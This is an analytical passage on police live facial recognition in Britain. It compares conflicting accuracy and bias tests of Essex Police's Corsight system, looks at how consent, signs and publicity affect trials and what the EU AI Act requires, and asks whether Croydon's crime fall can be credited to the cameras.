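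The same argument arose again in October 2025 over the force's ten false alerts from the previous year, eight of which were for Black people. The BBC reported that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. The 95% interval for the Black share of false alerts runs from about 49% to 94%. Eight or more out of ten would happen by chance about 1% of the time if 40% of the people walking past were Black, and about 17% of the time if 60% were. Judging whether the result is surprising therefore requires an estimate of who walked past.

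A larger study could answer the question, but it would need about 25 wrongly flagged people to have an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference at a threshold of 0.60. Under the 2022 conditions, that would take around 1,400 volunteers. The force could also pool its operational false alerts over several years, as long as it recorded the software version and threshold for each one and estimated the crowd's ethnic mix from a sample of the footage before deleting the footage.

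## Why did two independent tests of the same system disagree?

Two teams tested Essex Police's live facial recognition software at the force's usual threshold of 55 and published their results in March 2026. The National Physical Laboratory found that it recognised 89% of the people on the watchlist who walked past. Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey, of the University of Cambridge, found that it recognised 50.7%, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

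How many listed people the force missed depends on the software's recognition rate. The force's *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) reports 350 correct alerts by the time the force paused its deployments in August 2025. About 40 other listed people walked past undetected if the software recognises 89% of them, and about 340 did if it recognises 50.7%.

### A live street and a stored video

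Essex Police began regular deployments of live facial recognition in August 2024, using software from Corsight. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that experts criticised the force for relying on tests of other forces' software. For example, the force had promised to set its threshold at "0.6 or above" to treat groups fairly, but that number came from the laboratory's test of NEC's product. Each company has its own scale, so a score of 0.6 from NEC's software is not necessarily equivalent to 0.6 from Corsight's.

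Both new tests examined Corsight's software, but in very different ways. The table combines details from Jennings, Liberty Investigates, the National Physical Laboratory and Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*, which quotes the Cambridge report.

| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Chelmsford, February 2025 | London and Cardiff, July and August 2022 |
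| People | 188 actors | 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras |
| Size of sample | 2,251 observations | 3,988 passes |
| How the software ran | Live, on the cameras of police vans | Offline, on saved video from other forces' deployments |
| Hit rate at 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black hit rate minus White hit rate | About 10 points | About 3 points |
| Team's conclusion | Significant difference | No significant difference |

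The laboratory classed its work as a technology evaluation, whereas the Cambridge test was much closer to ordinary use in Essex. Jennings also cites a 2022 competition run by the US Department of Homeland Security, in which Corsight's software achieved a matching rate of 99.8%. The three figures probably describe different versions of the software, but they fall in the order one would expect as test conditions get closer to street use.

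### What could explain a gap of 39 points?

Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Even if each actor's repeated walks added no information, leaving only 188 independent results, chance would rarely move the Cambridge figure by more than about seven points. Watchlist length is also an unlikely cause. It hardly affects the hit rate, and the Essex lists averaged about 2,000 images, far fewer than the laboratory's.

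Place and weather probably explain some of the gap. The laboratory's hit rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus, and was 91% in Oxford Street a week later. If the rate on the same street can change by seven points in a week, a single figure for the software is not very informative. But the hit rate in Chelmsford in February was more than 33 points below the laboratory's lowest daily rate, and the laboratory had no winter footage for comparison.

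The cameras may also explain the disagreement, because the laboratory did not test the ones Essex used. According to Essex Police's procedure of April 2026, a typical two-megapixel camera has enough resolution for only three or four people side by side. If the software has to process too many faces at once, it may skip frames to catch up and miss people, a problem that software running on saved video can avoid because it doesn't have to work in real time.

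The photographs may also have contributed to the disagreement, if the pictures on the Chelmsford watchlist were older or lower in quality than the laboratory's same-day portraits. The software version may have differed too. The laboratory tested Apollo 4, but Jennings doesn't give the version used in the Cambridge test.

Results at other thresholds could narrow down the cause. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 45 to 63 reduced the hit rate only from 94% to 83%, so most volunteers must have scored well above 55. Bland and Verrey also measured accuracy at several thresholds. If their hit rate rises steeply as the threshold falls, the cameras in Chelmsford captured faces, but not clearly enough. If it stays near 50%, the software often had no usable face to compare.

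The force also has some weak evidence. After a deployment in Southend in October 2024, staff replayed the footage at a threshold of 40 and got alerts for nine people instead of five. They compared the pictures by eye and thought the four extra people were probably on the watchlist. Missing four of nine would be surprising, because in the laboratory's test only about one in 16 of the passes recognised at 40 was missed at 55.

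However, a threshold of 40 also lets in more lookalikes. The deployment scanned 39,401 faces against a list of 1,322 people. The laboratory's false alert rates, scaled to a list of that size, imply about one false alert if everyone scanned had the White volunteers' rate, and eight or nine at the average rate. Some or all of the four could therefore have been strangers.

Cameras, light, crowd, processing, photographs and possibly software all changed between the two tests. The published results can't show how much each contributed.

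### Why only one team found a significant difference

Both teams found that the software recognised Black men best. In Chelmsford, its recognition rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black participants than for White ones, and it recognised men more often than women. In the laboratory, the recognition rates were 90.8% for Black volunteers and 87.6% for White ones, a gap that was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

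The small sample is only part of the explanation. The 95% interval for the laboratory's gap runs from about −1 to +7 points, which rules out a ten-point gap under the conditions of its test. But gaps in hit rates tend to shrink when the software recognises nearly everyone, so the miss rates matter too. In the laboratory's test, the software missed 12.4% of passes by White volunteers and 9.2% by Black volunteers, so it missed White volunteers about a third more often. If the hit rates in Chelmsford were 48% for White people and 58% for Black people, which would roughly fit the published totals, the software missed White people about a quarter more often there (52% against 42%). The two teams may therefore have found the same tendency, with the laboratory testing in easier conditions.

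The statistical method also matters. The laboratory compared volunteers by their individual hit rates. The Cambridge sample had about 12 observations per actor. The gap between the invented rates of 48% and 58% is about four standard errors if every observation counts as independent, assuming all the observations were of listed people. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the gap falls to about two standard errors, which is on the edge of significance. The Cambridge finding could therefore be strong or borderline, depending on how the researchers handled repeated walks.

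The teams also counted false alerts. Cambridge observed six, four of them for Black participants, who accounted for 536 of the 2,251 observations. If everyone had the same risk of a false alert and the six alerts were independent, four or more would be for Black participants only about 3% of the time. The report said the imbalance was unlikely to be due to chance alone but called the finding suggestive rather than conclusive. That caution seems right with only six alerts, especially since one actor could have caused several of them.

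Jennings nevertheless summarises the Cambridge results as showing no disparity in incorrect identification, possibly because his summary covers only the threshold of 55. He also says that, according to the report, the threshold could be lowered without causing false alerts, so the six may have occurred at even lower settings.

The laboratory found a similar pattern at low thresholds. At a threshold of 50, ten volunteers caused 21 false alerts. The published rates imply that about 19 of those alerts were for Black volunteers, two for Asian volunteers and none for White volunteers. The laboratory classed that variation as significant. At 55, only three people caused false alerts, too few to show whether the difference persisted.

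### Can it be unfair to recognise one group better?

Bland told Liberty Investigates and the Guardian that an offender who passes the cameras in Essex is more likely to be identified if they are Black. Two people wanted for the same offence would then have different chances of arrest because of their ethnicity. With the invented rates, if 100 Black and 100 White wanted people walked past, the police would receive 58 alerts for the Black people and 48 for the White people. An arrest can lead to bail conditions or a court order, and either can put someone on a later watchlist, so the difference could grow over time.

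Defenders of the system can reply that everyone it correctly flags was on the list, and that nobody has a right to escape arrest because the software is bad at recognising people like them. Improving the software's recognition of White suspects could also close the gap without letting any Black suspects go. Some people on the list are missing or at risk and benefit from a higher hit rate, so on this view the gap gives White missing children, not Black suspects, reason to complain.

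These are good arguments if the police compile the list fairly, but they are weaker if officers are quicker to list people from some communities than others, because a higher hit rate would then add to the existing imbalance. Essex Police do not routinely record the demographic make-up of their watchlists, so they can't easily check for this.

The force examined its past deployments and found no sign of disparity after an alert, an intervention or an arrest. But Bland was concerned about who gets an alert at all. When the local data ethics committee asked about disparities in November 2025, the force acknowledged that it could not determine whom the algorithm had missed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

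### The pause

Essex Police have given two accounts of why they paused. Their summary of the testing says they did so after receiving the Cambridge report, three months before the laboratory's. Jennings dates the pause to 26 August 2025 and links it to three false alerts in the previous nine days, though he also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge results. Both the report and the false alerts may have contributed to the decision.

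Of the three false alerts, one came from a tiny image that the system should have rejected, and another scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third matched a stranger with a side-on photograph of a missing child and scored 75.46, so a higher threshold such as 60 would not have prevented it. No false alert in the laboratory's test scored above 61, but that test could easily have missed this kind of error because its watchlist contained custody-style photographs, which normally show people from the front.

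On its website, the force blames poor-quality images for all its false alerts. This explanation is only partly convincing, since Jennings describes the second image as reasonable and the third was more than twice the recommended file size. A sharp photograph can still be unsuitable if it shows the wrong side of someone's face.

Corsight changed the settings so that the system rejects watchlist faces less than 100 pixels wide. The software also now tries to match a live face only once it is 60 pixels wide, up from 50. The supplier says it has also altered the algorithm to reduce the difference in hit rates, and Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras* reports that the force believes this corrected the problem. Jennings lists no repeat of the Chelmsford test on the altered software, so the only evidence of improvement is the supplier's statement.

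The ethics committee advised Essex Police not to ignore either study. It also suggested bringing the two teams together to work out why their results differed, according to ecda's December minutes. This was probably the most useful advice the force received. The force says it adopted the committee's recommendations and favoured neither report. But it kept the threshold at 55, which the laboratory had called equitable, although it says the Cambridge team suggested a lower one.

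The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, audited the force in November 2025. ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) records that the force consented to the audit. Biometric Update reports that the ICO found a "reasonable" level of assurance for live facial recognition and a "high" level for searches of recorded images. Those ratings concern compliance with data protection law, so they don't show whether the hit rate is 51% or 89%. The ICO did tell the force to reduce the accuracy and bias risks before resuming. ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) also calls on all forces to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of watchlists.

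### The restart

The force resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the supplier's figures for the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and 57 arrests.

Zero false matches is a good result, but it doesn't show that the changes worked. Before the pause, the force recorded four false alerts among about 2.6 million faces. At that rate, scanning 353,000 faces would produce no false alerts about 58% of the time.

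The rise in alerts is more striking, from one for every 7,300 faces before the pause to one for every 2,000 after it. The software may have become better at recognising people, but the police may also have chosen better locations or put more local people on the list. The new 60-pixel minimum could even have reduced the number of faces the system counts. The force would need to send known people past the cameras again to find out whether the hit rate had improved.

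### Which test should guide which decision?

The laboratory's test is better for comparing products, because it can run each one on the same footage. NEC's software also recognised 89% of passes in that footage, with a false positive rate of 0.30% against Corsight's 0.17%. Those rates come from only 12 false alerts for NEC and seven for Corsight, too few to establish that Corsight's software is better.

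The Cambridge figure is the better starting point for deciding whether the vans are worth their cost, because it comes from the force's own equipment on a street in Essex. One test in February can't represent a whole year, but a force that budgets for an 89% hit rate should first show that it can come close to that outside the laboratory.

Choosing a threshold requires evidence from both tests. Paul Taylor, the police scientific adviser, used the laboratory's results to estimate that a threshold of 51 would gain only 1.7% in identifications. The software already recognised 89% of passes in the laboratory's footage, so there was little room to improve. In Chelmsford it missed about half, so a lower threshold might identify many more people, or hardly any if the cameras had failed to capture their faces.

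The laboratory's results also support a lower threshold more than its headline finding suggests. It judged a threshold of 50 inequitable for a list of 18,000 images but equitable for a list of 1,800, which is much closer to the size Essex uses. Even a threshold of 45 passed with the shorter list. Black women had the highest false positive rate, but their expected rate at 45 was about 1 in 2,000, below the police limit of 1 in 1,000.

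"Equitable" overstates that result, because Black women would still get far more false alerts than White women, none of whom triggered one at 45. A force could reasonably stay at 55 to avoid those extra stops, but it should say that it is accepting more missed suspects, and possibly a larger gap in hit rates, in exchange for fewer false alerts.

### A test that could settle it

A new test would need to change one thing at a time. The force could send volunteers past its vans, save the video, and then rerun the software on it under different conditions.

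| Comparison | What the difference would show |
|---|---|
| Live results against a replay of the same video | How many people the software misses because it has to keep up with the crowd |
| Same-day photographs against typical watchlist photographs | The effect of image quality |
| The February 2025 software against the current version | Whether the supplier's changes helped |
| Essex cameras against cameras like those used in 2022, side by side | The effect of the cameras, in the same light and crowd |
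| Summer against winter, and quiet hours against busy ones | The effect of light and crowding |

The organisers should also spread each ethnic group evenly across the days, unlike in 2022. At rates like those invented for Chelmsford, a test would need about 140 people per group, each walking past ten times, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, whereas Cambridge had 188 actors across all groups.

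Before recruiting any volunteers, each team could analyse the other's existing results using its own statistical method. If the laboratory's method made the Cambridge difference non-significant, the disagreement over significance would be at least partly due to the teams' different statistical methods. If the difference remained significant, the teams could concentrate on what was different about Chelmsford.

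## How do consent, signs and publicity affect a trial?

What organisers tell people about a trial, and what choice they give them, affects its results as well as its ethics. Volunteers in a seeded test know about the cameras and have agreed to walk past them, but other passers-by may find out only if they notice a sign. The people the police most want to find have the strongest reason to turn back when they see one.

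### Consent, notice and legal authority

The word "consent" is often used for three things. People consent when they agree to take part after learning what is involved, and could have refused without being put at a disadvantage. Notice means only that the organiser has told people what is happening. Legal authority means that the law lets the organiser go ahead whether or not anyone agrees. A police force can have legal authority without consent, and a shop can put up a sign without having consent or legal authority.

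| Trial | Basis for searching for people on the watchlist | What other passers-by got |
|---|---|---|
| London | Legal authority, from general police powers | Notice, through signs and leaflets |
| South Wales | Legal authority, from general police powers | No request for consent |
| Berlin | Volunteers' consent | Notice, and a marked route around the cameras |
| Nice | Volunteers' consent | Notice at the gate; the city treated entering as agreement |

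The two British forces relied on the common law, judge-made law that gives officers broad powers to keep the peace and prevent crime. Fussey and Murray thought this was probably inadequate in London, because no law explicitly authorised the technology and the public had no clear online guidance on how the police would use it. The judges in *Bridges* later confirmed that scanning faces in public interferes with the right to privacy, but did not rule on whether police use of the technology is lawful in general.

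The Metropolitan Police also treated consent as fundamental, which caused confusion. The government's code on surveillance cameras calls for informed consent "on the part of the community", by analogy with the British idea of policing by consent. That idea refers to general public support, but a community can support something that some of its members refuse. If 60% of residents approve of the cameras in a survey, the other 40% have not agreed to be scanned.

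In Berlin, the federal data protection commissioner approved the trial on condition that the volunteers gave informed consent. It later emerged that their transmitters also recorded speed and temperature, which the organisers had not told them about. Blue stickers marked the area where the cameras were searching, and white ones marked a way around it. Critics argued that commuters who walked through the blue area were also research participants, and that the organisers should have asked for their consent. Commuters could take the white route instead, but those who hurried along their usual path had not necessarily chosen to take part.

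### What people in London could see and do

Fussey and Murray say consent is meaningful only if people understand what they are agreeing to, have a real alternative and can choose it without penalty. The London trials did not reliably meet any of these conditions.

Uniformed police officers explained the cameras to passers-by, sometimes at great length, and the force printed 1,400 leaflets for the second Stratford deployment. The two researchers regularly saw officers handing out leaflets, although some civil liberties groups said they handed out very few. However, the Stratford leaflets gave less information about the purpose of the cameras and whom the police were looking for than the leaflets for the 2017 carnival. The force restored some of this detail for Soho, then went back to the Stratford version for Romford.

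On the first morning in Soho, people could read the signs only after they had walked through the cameras' view, and the van was unmarked. The force moved to Leicester Square that afternoon and put a sign against the van. At the other deployments, people reached the signs only seconds before they entered the cameras' view, which left little time to read about an unfamiliar technology and make a decision. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, whose staff talked to passers-by at most of the deployments, could count on one hand the people who had seemed really informed.

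How easily people could avoid the cameras also varied. In Romford, they could cross the street, and Leicester Square had other entrances. At Stratford, they had to walk an extra 18 minutes or pay to go through the Underground station's ticket barriers. None of the public information showed the cameras' range, so even in Romford people may not have realised how easy the cameras were to avoid.

### What happened to people who avoided the cameras

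The police changed their instructions about people avoiding the cameras as the trials went on. At Stratford, the briefing told officers that turning back was not suspicious in itself, because people have a right to privacy. It then described turning back as evidence that the cameras were disrupting crime. In Soho, the force told officers to consider stopping anyone who seemed to be avoiding the cameras intentionally. The police said they had made no such stops there, but Carlo described officers checking the identity of a young man who had pulled a scarf over his face because of the cold. In Romford, the force left officers to judge whether avoidance was suspicious.

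Officers made eight arrests on the first day in Romford, only two of them because of alerts from the van. Four others followed apparent attempts to avoid the cameras. One person hid their face with a hood while walking past. An officer found this suspicious and checked the face on a handheld device, which matched it with someone wanted for a serious offence. Two people ran down a side street after passing the information boards, and another avoided the van. Officers searched these three and arrested them for drug offences. The last two people arrested were suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught nearby.

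The most disputed case that day ended in a £90 fine for a man who had covered his mouth and chin with a scarf. Civil liberties observers said the police had goaded him until he swore, while the police said he had become aggressive and abusive. One of the Essex researchers watched unreleased media footage, which showed the confrontation escalating. Early in the confrontation, an officer photographed the man with a handheld device, which found no match on the watchlist.

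The four arrests don't show how good a clue avoiding the cameras is, because nobody counted the people who avoided them and were left alone. Four arrests would make avoidance a strong clue if five people avoided the cameras that day, but a weak one if 200 did. The police still have a reasonable argument for paying attention to avoidance. An officer who sees two people read a sign and run may well have grounds for suspicion, and one of the four people arrested was wanted for something serious.

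Treating avoidance as suspicious undermines consent, because people cannot refuse freely if they risk a police search by turning back. Some people who object to the cameras will walk past them to avoid trouble, so evaluators will underestimate how many object. Arrests for avoidance can also inflate the results. Two of the eight Romford arrests came from the van's alerts, so crediting the cameras with all eight would quadruple the count. The deployment ended early, at about 4:30 pm, because too many officers were busy with the arrests of people who had refused to walk past.

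The person with the hood was on the watchlist and passed the cameras without triggering an alert. This miss would have gone undetected in the trial if an officer had not intervened.

Describing avoidance as "disruption" also makes it impossible for a trial to fail, because an alert for a wanted person counts as success, and the absence of wanted people is taken as evidence that the cameras drove them away. A protocol should therefore specify whether the main aim is detection or deterrence. It should also state that avoidance alone is not a reason to stop someone, and require officers to record separately any arrests that did not start with an alert.

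### Which results change, and in which direction

Whether signs bias a trial depends on what the trial is meant to predict. If the police will always put up signs, a trial needs the same signs to give a fair estimate of routine use. But a first trial may attract much more publicity and have more attentive staff than later routine deployments. The table shows the likely errors compared with routine use.

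| Measure | Using volunteers | Extra signs and publicity | Staff who know that someone is studying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | Too high, because volunteers cooperate and often have recent photographs | Too low if wanted people cover their faces; leaves out those who stay away | Too high if they set up the cameras with unusual care |
| False alerts per face scanned | Perhaps slightly too low, because volunteers' faces are clearer | Little change, unless some groups avoid the cameras more than others | Little change in alerts, but possibly fewer wrongful stops |
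| Arrests | None to measure | Too few from alerts; too many overall if officers arrest people for avoidance | Probably too many, because staff try harder |
| Crime nearby | No useful evidence | Too low if the publicity deters offenders | Probably too low, though keen officers may also record more offences |

Signs affect precision especially strongly. In the invented crowd of 100,000 with 20 listed people, the software raised 16 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, a precision of 14%. If a sign turned away half of the listed people but only 1% of everyone else, the software would raise eight correct alerts and about 99 false ones. Precision would fall to about 7%, even though the software was just as good at recognising faces.

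Incentives can distort a volunteer trial too. The Berlin organisers gave each volunteer a €25 gift card, and gave Apple watches to a few of those who passed the cameras most often. These rewards probably produced more data, but much of it may have come from a few volunteers whose faces were unusually easy or hard for the software to recognise. The organisers could have paid everyone equally, or calculated a hit rate for each person and averaged those rates.

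Some London officers blamed publicity for the low number of alerts at the second Stratford deployment, where the system raised one in ten hours. One officer told Fussey and Murray that everyone in the neighbourhood knew about the trial by the afternoon, but this was only an impression. Even if publicity kept wanted people away, that would not explain the drop from four alerts at the first deployment, because all four had wrongly flagged ordinary shoppers. A watchlist about a third shorter, along with chance, could explain the drop. Publicity might explain why there were no correct matches at the second deployment, but officers had not confirmed any at the first either.

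Staff may also behave differently because they know that someone is studying them. This is called the Hawthorne effect, after an American factory where studies of workers' output began in the 1920s, although later analysts have questioned how clearly the original data show it. The London officers had academics in their control room, which might have made them more careful about matches. Yet at Stratford they acted on every alert they could respond to. The observers may have made no difference, or the officers' wish to make the trial look useful may have outweighed any extra caution.

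Evaluators could learn more about how observers affect officers by choosing at random which deployments the observers attend. They could then use the system's logs to compare how often officers rejected an alert, and how long they took to decide, with and without observers.

### How to measure the effect of a sign

The simplest method is to compare pedestrian counts with and without the signs. If counts for similar hours normally vary by about 10%, evaluators need at least 63 hours of each for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% fall. They should spread both kinds of hours across the trial, because otherwise a drop caused by a rainy week could be mistaken for avoidance.

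Such counts show whether the public in general is staying away, but not whether wanted people are. If a crowd of 100,000 would normally include 20 wanted people and they all stayed at home, the count would fall by 0.02%.

Ordinary cameras or human counters on the approach to the sign can record how many people turn back, cross the road or cover their faces, without identifying anyone. Evaluators need the same counts from days without a sign, because some people turn back anyway. If 12 in every 1,000 people turn back on an ordinary day and 30 in every 1,000 do when there is a sign, the sign accounts for 18 of those 30.

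Scanning people before they reach the sign would show whether wanted people were turning back when they saw it, but it would also mean scanning everyone before telling them. The police did this by accident on the first morning in Soho, then moved the van and corrected the signs. The day therefore included both arrangements, but it offers only a weak comparison because the location and time of day also changed and there were only five alerts in total.

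A randomised comparison would be fairer. Every deployment would have the normal signs, and a coin toss would decide which ones the police also announced on social media the day before. The watchlist, site and hours would stay as similar as possible. If *a* is the average number of correct alerts per day without the announcement and *b* the average with it, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about this many days of each kind:

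days ≈ 7.85 × (*a* + *b*) ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The six London deployments that the Essex researchers observed produced eight confirmed matches, or 1.3 per day. At that rate, the police would need about 35 days of each kind to detect a halving of the rate. At the nine alerts per deployment that Essex Police reported, six days of each kind might be enough. Both figures are minimums, because real days vary by more than chance alone.

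### What European law requires

Since 2 August 2026, the EU AI Act's *Article 61* has required organisers who test high-risk AI under the Act's real-world testing rules to get freely given, informed consent from the "subjects" beforehand. They must explain the test's aims, conditions, expected duration and any inconvenience. They must also tell people that they can refuse or withdraw without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and how to ask for a decision the system made about them to be reversed. Each person gets a copy of the dated consent record. *Recital 141*, in the Act's explanatory preamble, presents consent as one of the guarantees needed because such tests can have consequences for people.

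Under an exception in Article 60 of the EU AI Act, organisers of law enforcement tests can proceed without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and the organisers must delete the subjects' personal data afterwards. The Act's general prohibitions still apply during tests, including its tight limits on police use of live facial recognition in public.

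The exception seems to suit a silent test, in which the software looks for matches but nobody acts on them. It would not suit a trial like London's, because wrongly stopping a schoolboy is plainly a negative effect, and on an ordinary reading so is arresting someone after a correct match. The police could therefore use the exception to measure how well the software matches faces, but not to learn what officers do after an alert.

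The Act is less clear about whom the consent rule protects. It defines a subject as a person who participates in the test, which leaves open whether a commuter who walks past a camera is participating. If passers-by count as participants, a company testing cameras for a shopping centre would need a signed record of consent from every shopper, which is hardly practical. Otherwise, the rule protects only volunteers, who have already chosen to be there. The rules apply to tests that developers run before they sell a system or put it into service, so they may not cover a city trying out a product that is already on the market.

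The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments that took effect in July, allows real-world tests of more kinds of AI, including some in regulated products such as medical devices. It also lets national governments permit tests of AI in certain other products, such as machinery, under the same consent rule. The European Union postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but not the rules on testing, and it did not change Article 61 or the law enforcement exception.

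### Would a secret trial be better?

A secret trial would avoid most of these distortions. Wanted people would have no signs to react to, and nobody would cover their face because of the cameras. A secret trial might also explain a result like that of the London railway pilot, where the software raised no correct alerts among half a million faces. If hidden cameras at the same stations found many wanted people, the signs and announcements would probably explain why the pilot found none.

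However, a secret trial is a poor guide to how a system will perform when used openly. A police force that plans to put signs beside its cameras needs to know how many people it will arrest with the signs in place. If a hidden camera led to ten arrests a day and one with a sign led to two, the force should base its budget on two arrests a day.

People also cannot refuse or complain about a trial they have never heard of. The London Policing Ethics Panel said that research without consent needs a compelling justification, and that such research should generally be in the interests of each person involved. Secretly scanning a shopper's face seems unlikely to meet that standard. British police would also face much heavier legal requirements for covert surveillance. If people later found out about a secret trial, they might reasonably distrust the force's next one, even if it was open.

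Organisers can get some of the benefits of secrecy without hiding the trial. For example, they could recruit regular commuters who agree to let cameras search for them at any of ten stations over the next three months, but not tell them which days or stations. The volunteers could withdraw at any time, and they would have little reason to walk differently on a particular morning. This seems compatible with Article 61, which requires organisers to explain the conditions and expected duration of a test but does not explicitly require them to give the exact times.

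For everyone else, each station could have permanent signs saying that facial recognition may be in use, and a clearly marked route without cameras. The police would choose the days at random and announce only the three-month period. They would have to accept that some wanted people will take the camera-free route every day. They could count how many people use that route, on days with and without the cameras, to at least measure how much of the crowd the trial was leaving out.

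## How can a trial show that the system changed crime or other outcomes?

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Metropolitan Police ran live facial recognition from fixed cameras at the two ends of Croydon's main shopping street. Officers carried out 24 operations and made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes the cameras were on. The force reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls were 21% lower. It has not published the evaluation it promised, but it plans to put fixed cameras in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

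Nobody disputes that the police made the arrests, but it is harder to determine how much of the fall in crime would have happened without the cameras.

### What else could have lowered crime in Croydon

The force compared the pilot with the previous year, which assumes that crime would otherwise have stayed the same. That assumption is probably wrong, because recorded offences across London fell by 3% in the year to March 2026, according to Greater London Authority figures. If crime in Croydon followed the same trend, that would account for more than a quarter of the reported fall.

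Some kinds of crime in Croydon were also falling before the fixed cameras arrived. Croydon BID's *Croydon police update for July 2025 from Inspector Miriam Chapman-Rosenfeld* (2025), published by a group of town-centre businesses, reports decreases of 21.5% in personal robbery and 24.8% in knife crime between April and July 2025.

The police chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot, so crime there might have fallen even without the cameras, an effect called regression to the mean. Suppose 20 town centres each average 1,000 crimes every six months, but one has just had an unlucky period with 1,100. The police are likely to choose that one for a trial. Its next total will probably be close to 1,000, a fall of about 9%, even if the cameras do nothing.

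The cameras also came with extra officers, who can reduce crime without any software. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* describes an earlier experiment in Philadelphia in which new recruits patrolled 60 randomly chosen hotspots on foot for 16 hours a day, five days a week. Those hotspots had 23% fewer crimes than 60 others without the patrols. The Croydon operations were much shorter, so their officers probably had a smaller effect. Croydon BID has also helped pay for extra police patrols before Christmas, and any increase in these between 2024 and 2025 would have affected the comparison.

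Chance could also explain some of the fall. The Metropolitan Police gave percentages but not the number of crimes. If crimes fell from 2,000 to 1,790, the drop would be more than three times its standard error, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. If they fell from 500 to about 448, the drop would be less than twice its standard error. Crime figures also vary more than this calculation assumes, because one gang of thieves can commit dozens of offences.

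Crime may fall near the cameras because some offenders have moved elsewhere, which evaluators call displacement. A shoplifter who sees the cameras can go to a different shopping street, and an evaluator who counts only crimes near the cameras would mistake that for a success.

The results could understate the benefit of facial recognition over having none, because the force was partly comparing fixed cameras with camera vans that already used it. Metropolitan Police's *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon*, a progress report after three months, gives 249 arrests from all live facial recognition in Croydon since the start of 2024. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026), a local news report, attributes 103 of them to the pilot, so the vans had led to 146 arrests before the pilot began.

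### Could 100 hours of cameras have done it?

One arrest every 35 minutes implies that the cameras were on for about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. Even if crime was three times as frequent during those hours, preventing all of it would have reduced the total by only about 7%. Most of a 10.5% fall would therefore have had to come from effects that lasted after the cameras were switched off.

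Such effects are plausible, because some of the people arrested may have been prolific thieves who then spent months in prison, and others may have become more cautious about offending in Croydon. The Spectator Australia argues that the fall probably reflects deterrence, citing strong evidence that people offend less when they expect to be caught. That evidence makes an effect more likely but does not show how large it was in Croydon.

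The fall in violence against women and girls is harder to interpret. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) notes that the force gave no evidence directly linking the fall to the technology. Much of this violence happens at home, out of sight of the cameras, although arresting a violent partner in the street could prevent a later attack.

The force could check whether the pattern of crime fits its explanation. If the cameras deterred people, crime should have fallen more near them than half a mile away, and perhaps more in the days just after an operation than in the days just before the next one. If crime fell equally everywhere and at all times, the cameras probably contributed little to the fall.

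The result also depends on the area and period chosen. After three months, the force reported a 12% fall in Fairfield ward, which includes the town centre. An undated Metropolitan Police message to residents linked the cameras to a 17% fall in the town centre. All three figures could be correct for different places or dates, but a protocol would have specified in advance which one counted.

### What a comparison area would add

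A comparison area is a similar place that does not get the cameras. Suppose crime fell by 10.5% in Croydon and by 6% in a similar town centre over the same months. The estimated effect of the cameras would be a reduction of 4.5 percentage points. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed equally in both places, such as the weather or a citywide campaign against phone theft.

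The measured effect depends heavily on which place the evaluators choose for comparison. The Greater London Authority's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London, after the Met boosts local policing* reports that neighbourhood crime, which includes robberies and thefts from the person, fell over 12 months by 36% in Westminster, 26% in Waltham Forest and 20% in Islington. Croydon would look like a failure compared with those boroughs. But the Metropolitan Police's *Neighbourhood crime significantly falls in London after Met boosts local policing* describes a sustained crackdown in Westminster, which makes Westminster a poor guide to what would have happened in Croydon under ordinary policing. The figures for the three boroughs also cover a narrower range of crimes.

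Evaluators can reduce this problem by choosing several comparison areas before seeing the results, and checking that crime there had risen and fallen in step with Croydon's in earlier years. They can then check how unusual Croydon's 10.5% drop was. If eight of 40 similar centres without new cameras had larger falls, Croydon's would be unremarkable. If none did, the evidence that the cameras reduced crime would be much stronger.

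Even a good comparison can fail to account for a local event, such as the closure of a nightclub. The police also chose Croydon for reasons that may have affected its crime trend. Random assignment deals with both problems better, because chance decides which places or days get the system. Differences still arise, but they don't systematically favour one side, and evaluators can calculate how large they are likely to be.

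### Would the police have made the arrests anyway?

Arrests also need to be compared with what would have happened without the cameras. One woman arrested in Croydon had been at large for more than 20 years, so ordinary methods had failed to find her. A man wanted for a rape in November 2025 was in custody by the end of March. The cameras may have led to his arrest sooner, which matters for a serious offence, but officers might well have found him at home a week later without them.

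The 37 arrests for breaching court-imposed conditions may be the strongest case for the cameras. Officers are unlikely to search door to door for a registered sex offender with an undeclared phone, and may discover the breach only because an alert leads them to speak to him.

The speed of the arrests is weak evidence of efficiency without the number of officers involved. If 15 officers worked on each operation, one arrest every 35 minutes would mean almost nine officer-hours per arrest. The Metropolitan Police say facial recognition finds wanted people significantly faster than knocking on doors, but the announcements include no comparable figure for officers knocking on doors.

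Charges are also an imperfect measure of success. The force said that 193 of the 249 people arrested in Croydon since 2024 had been charged or cautioned. Some of the other cases may still have been open, and someone returned to prison for breaking the terms of their release may not need a new charge. The figures therefore don't support Inside Croydon's conclusion that the cameras had not identified a criminal in almost a quarter of cases.

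### The Cambridge study of crime in Essex

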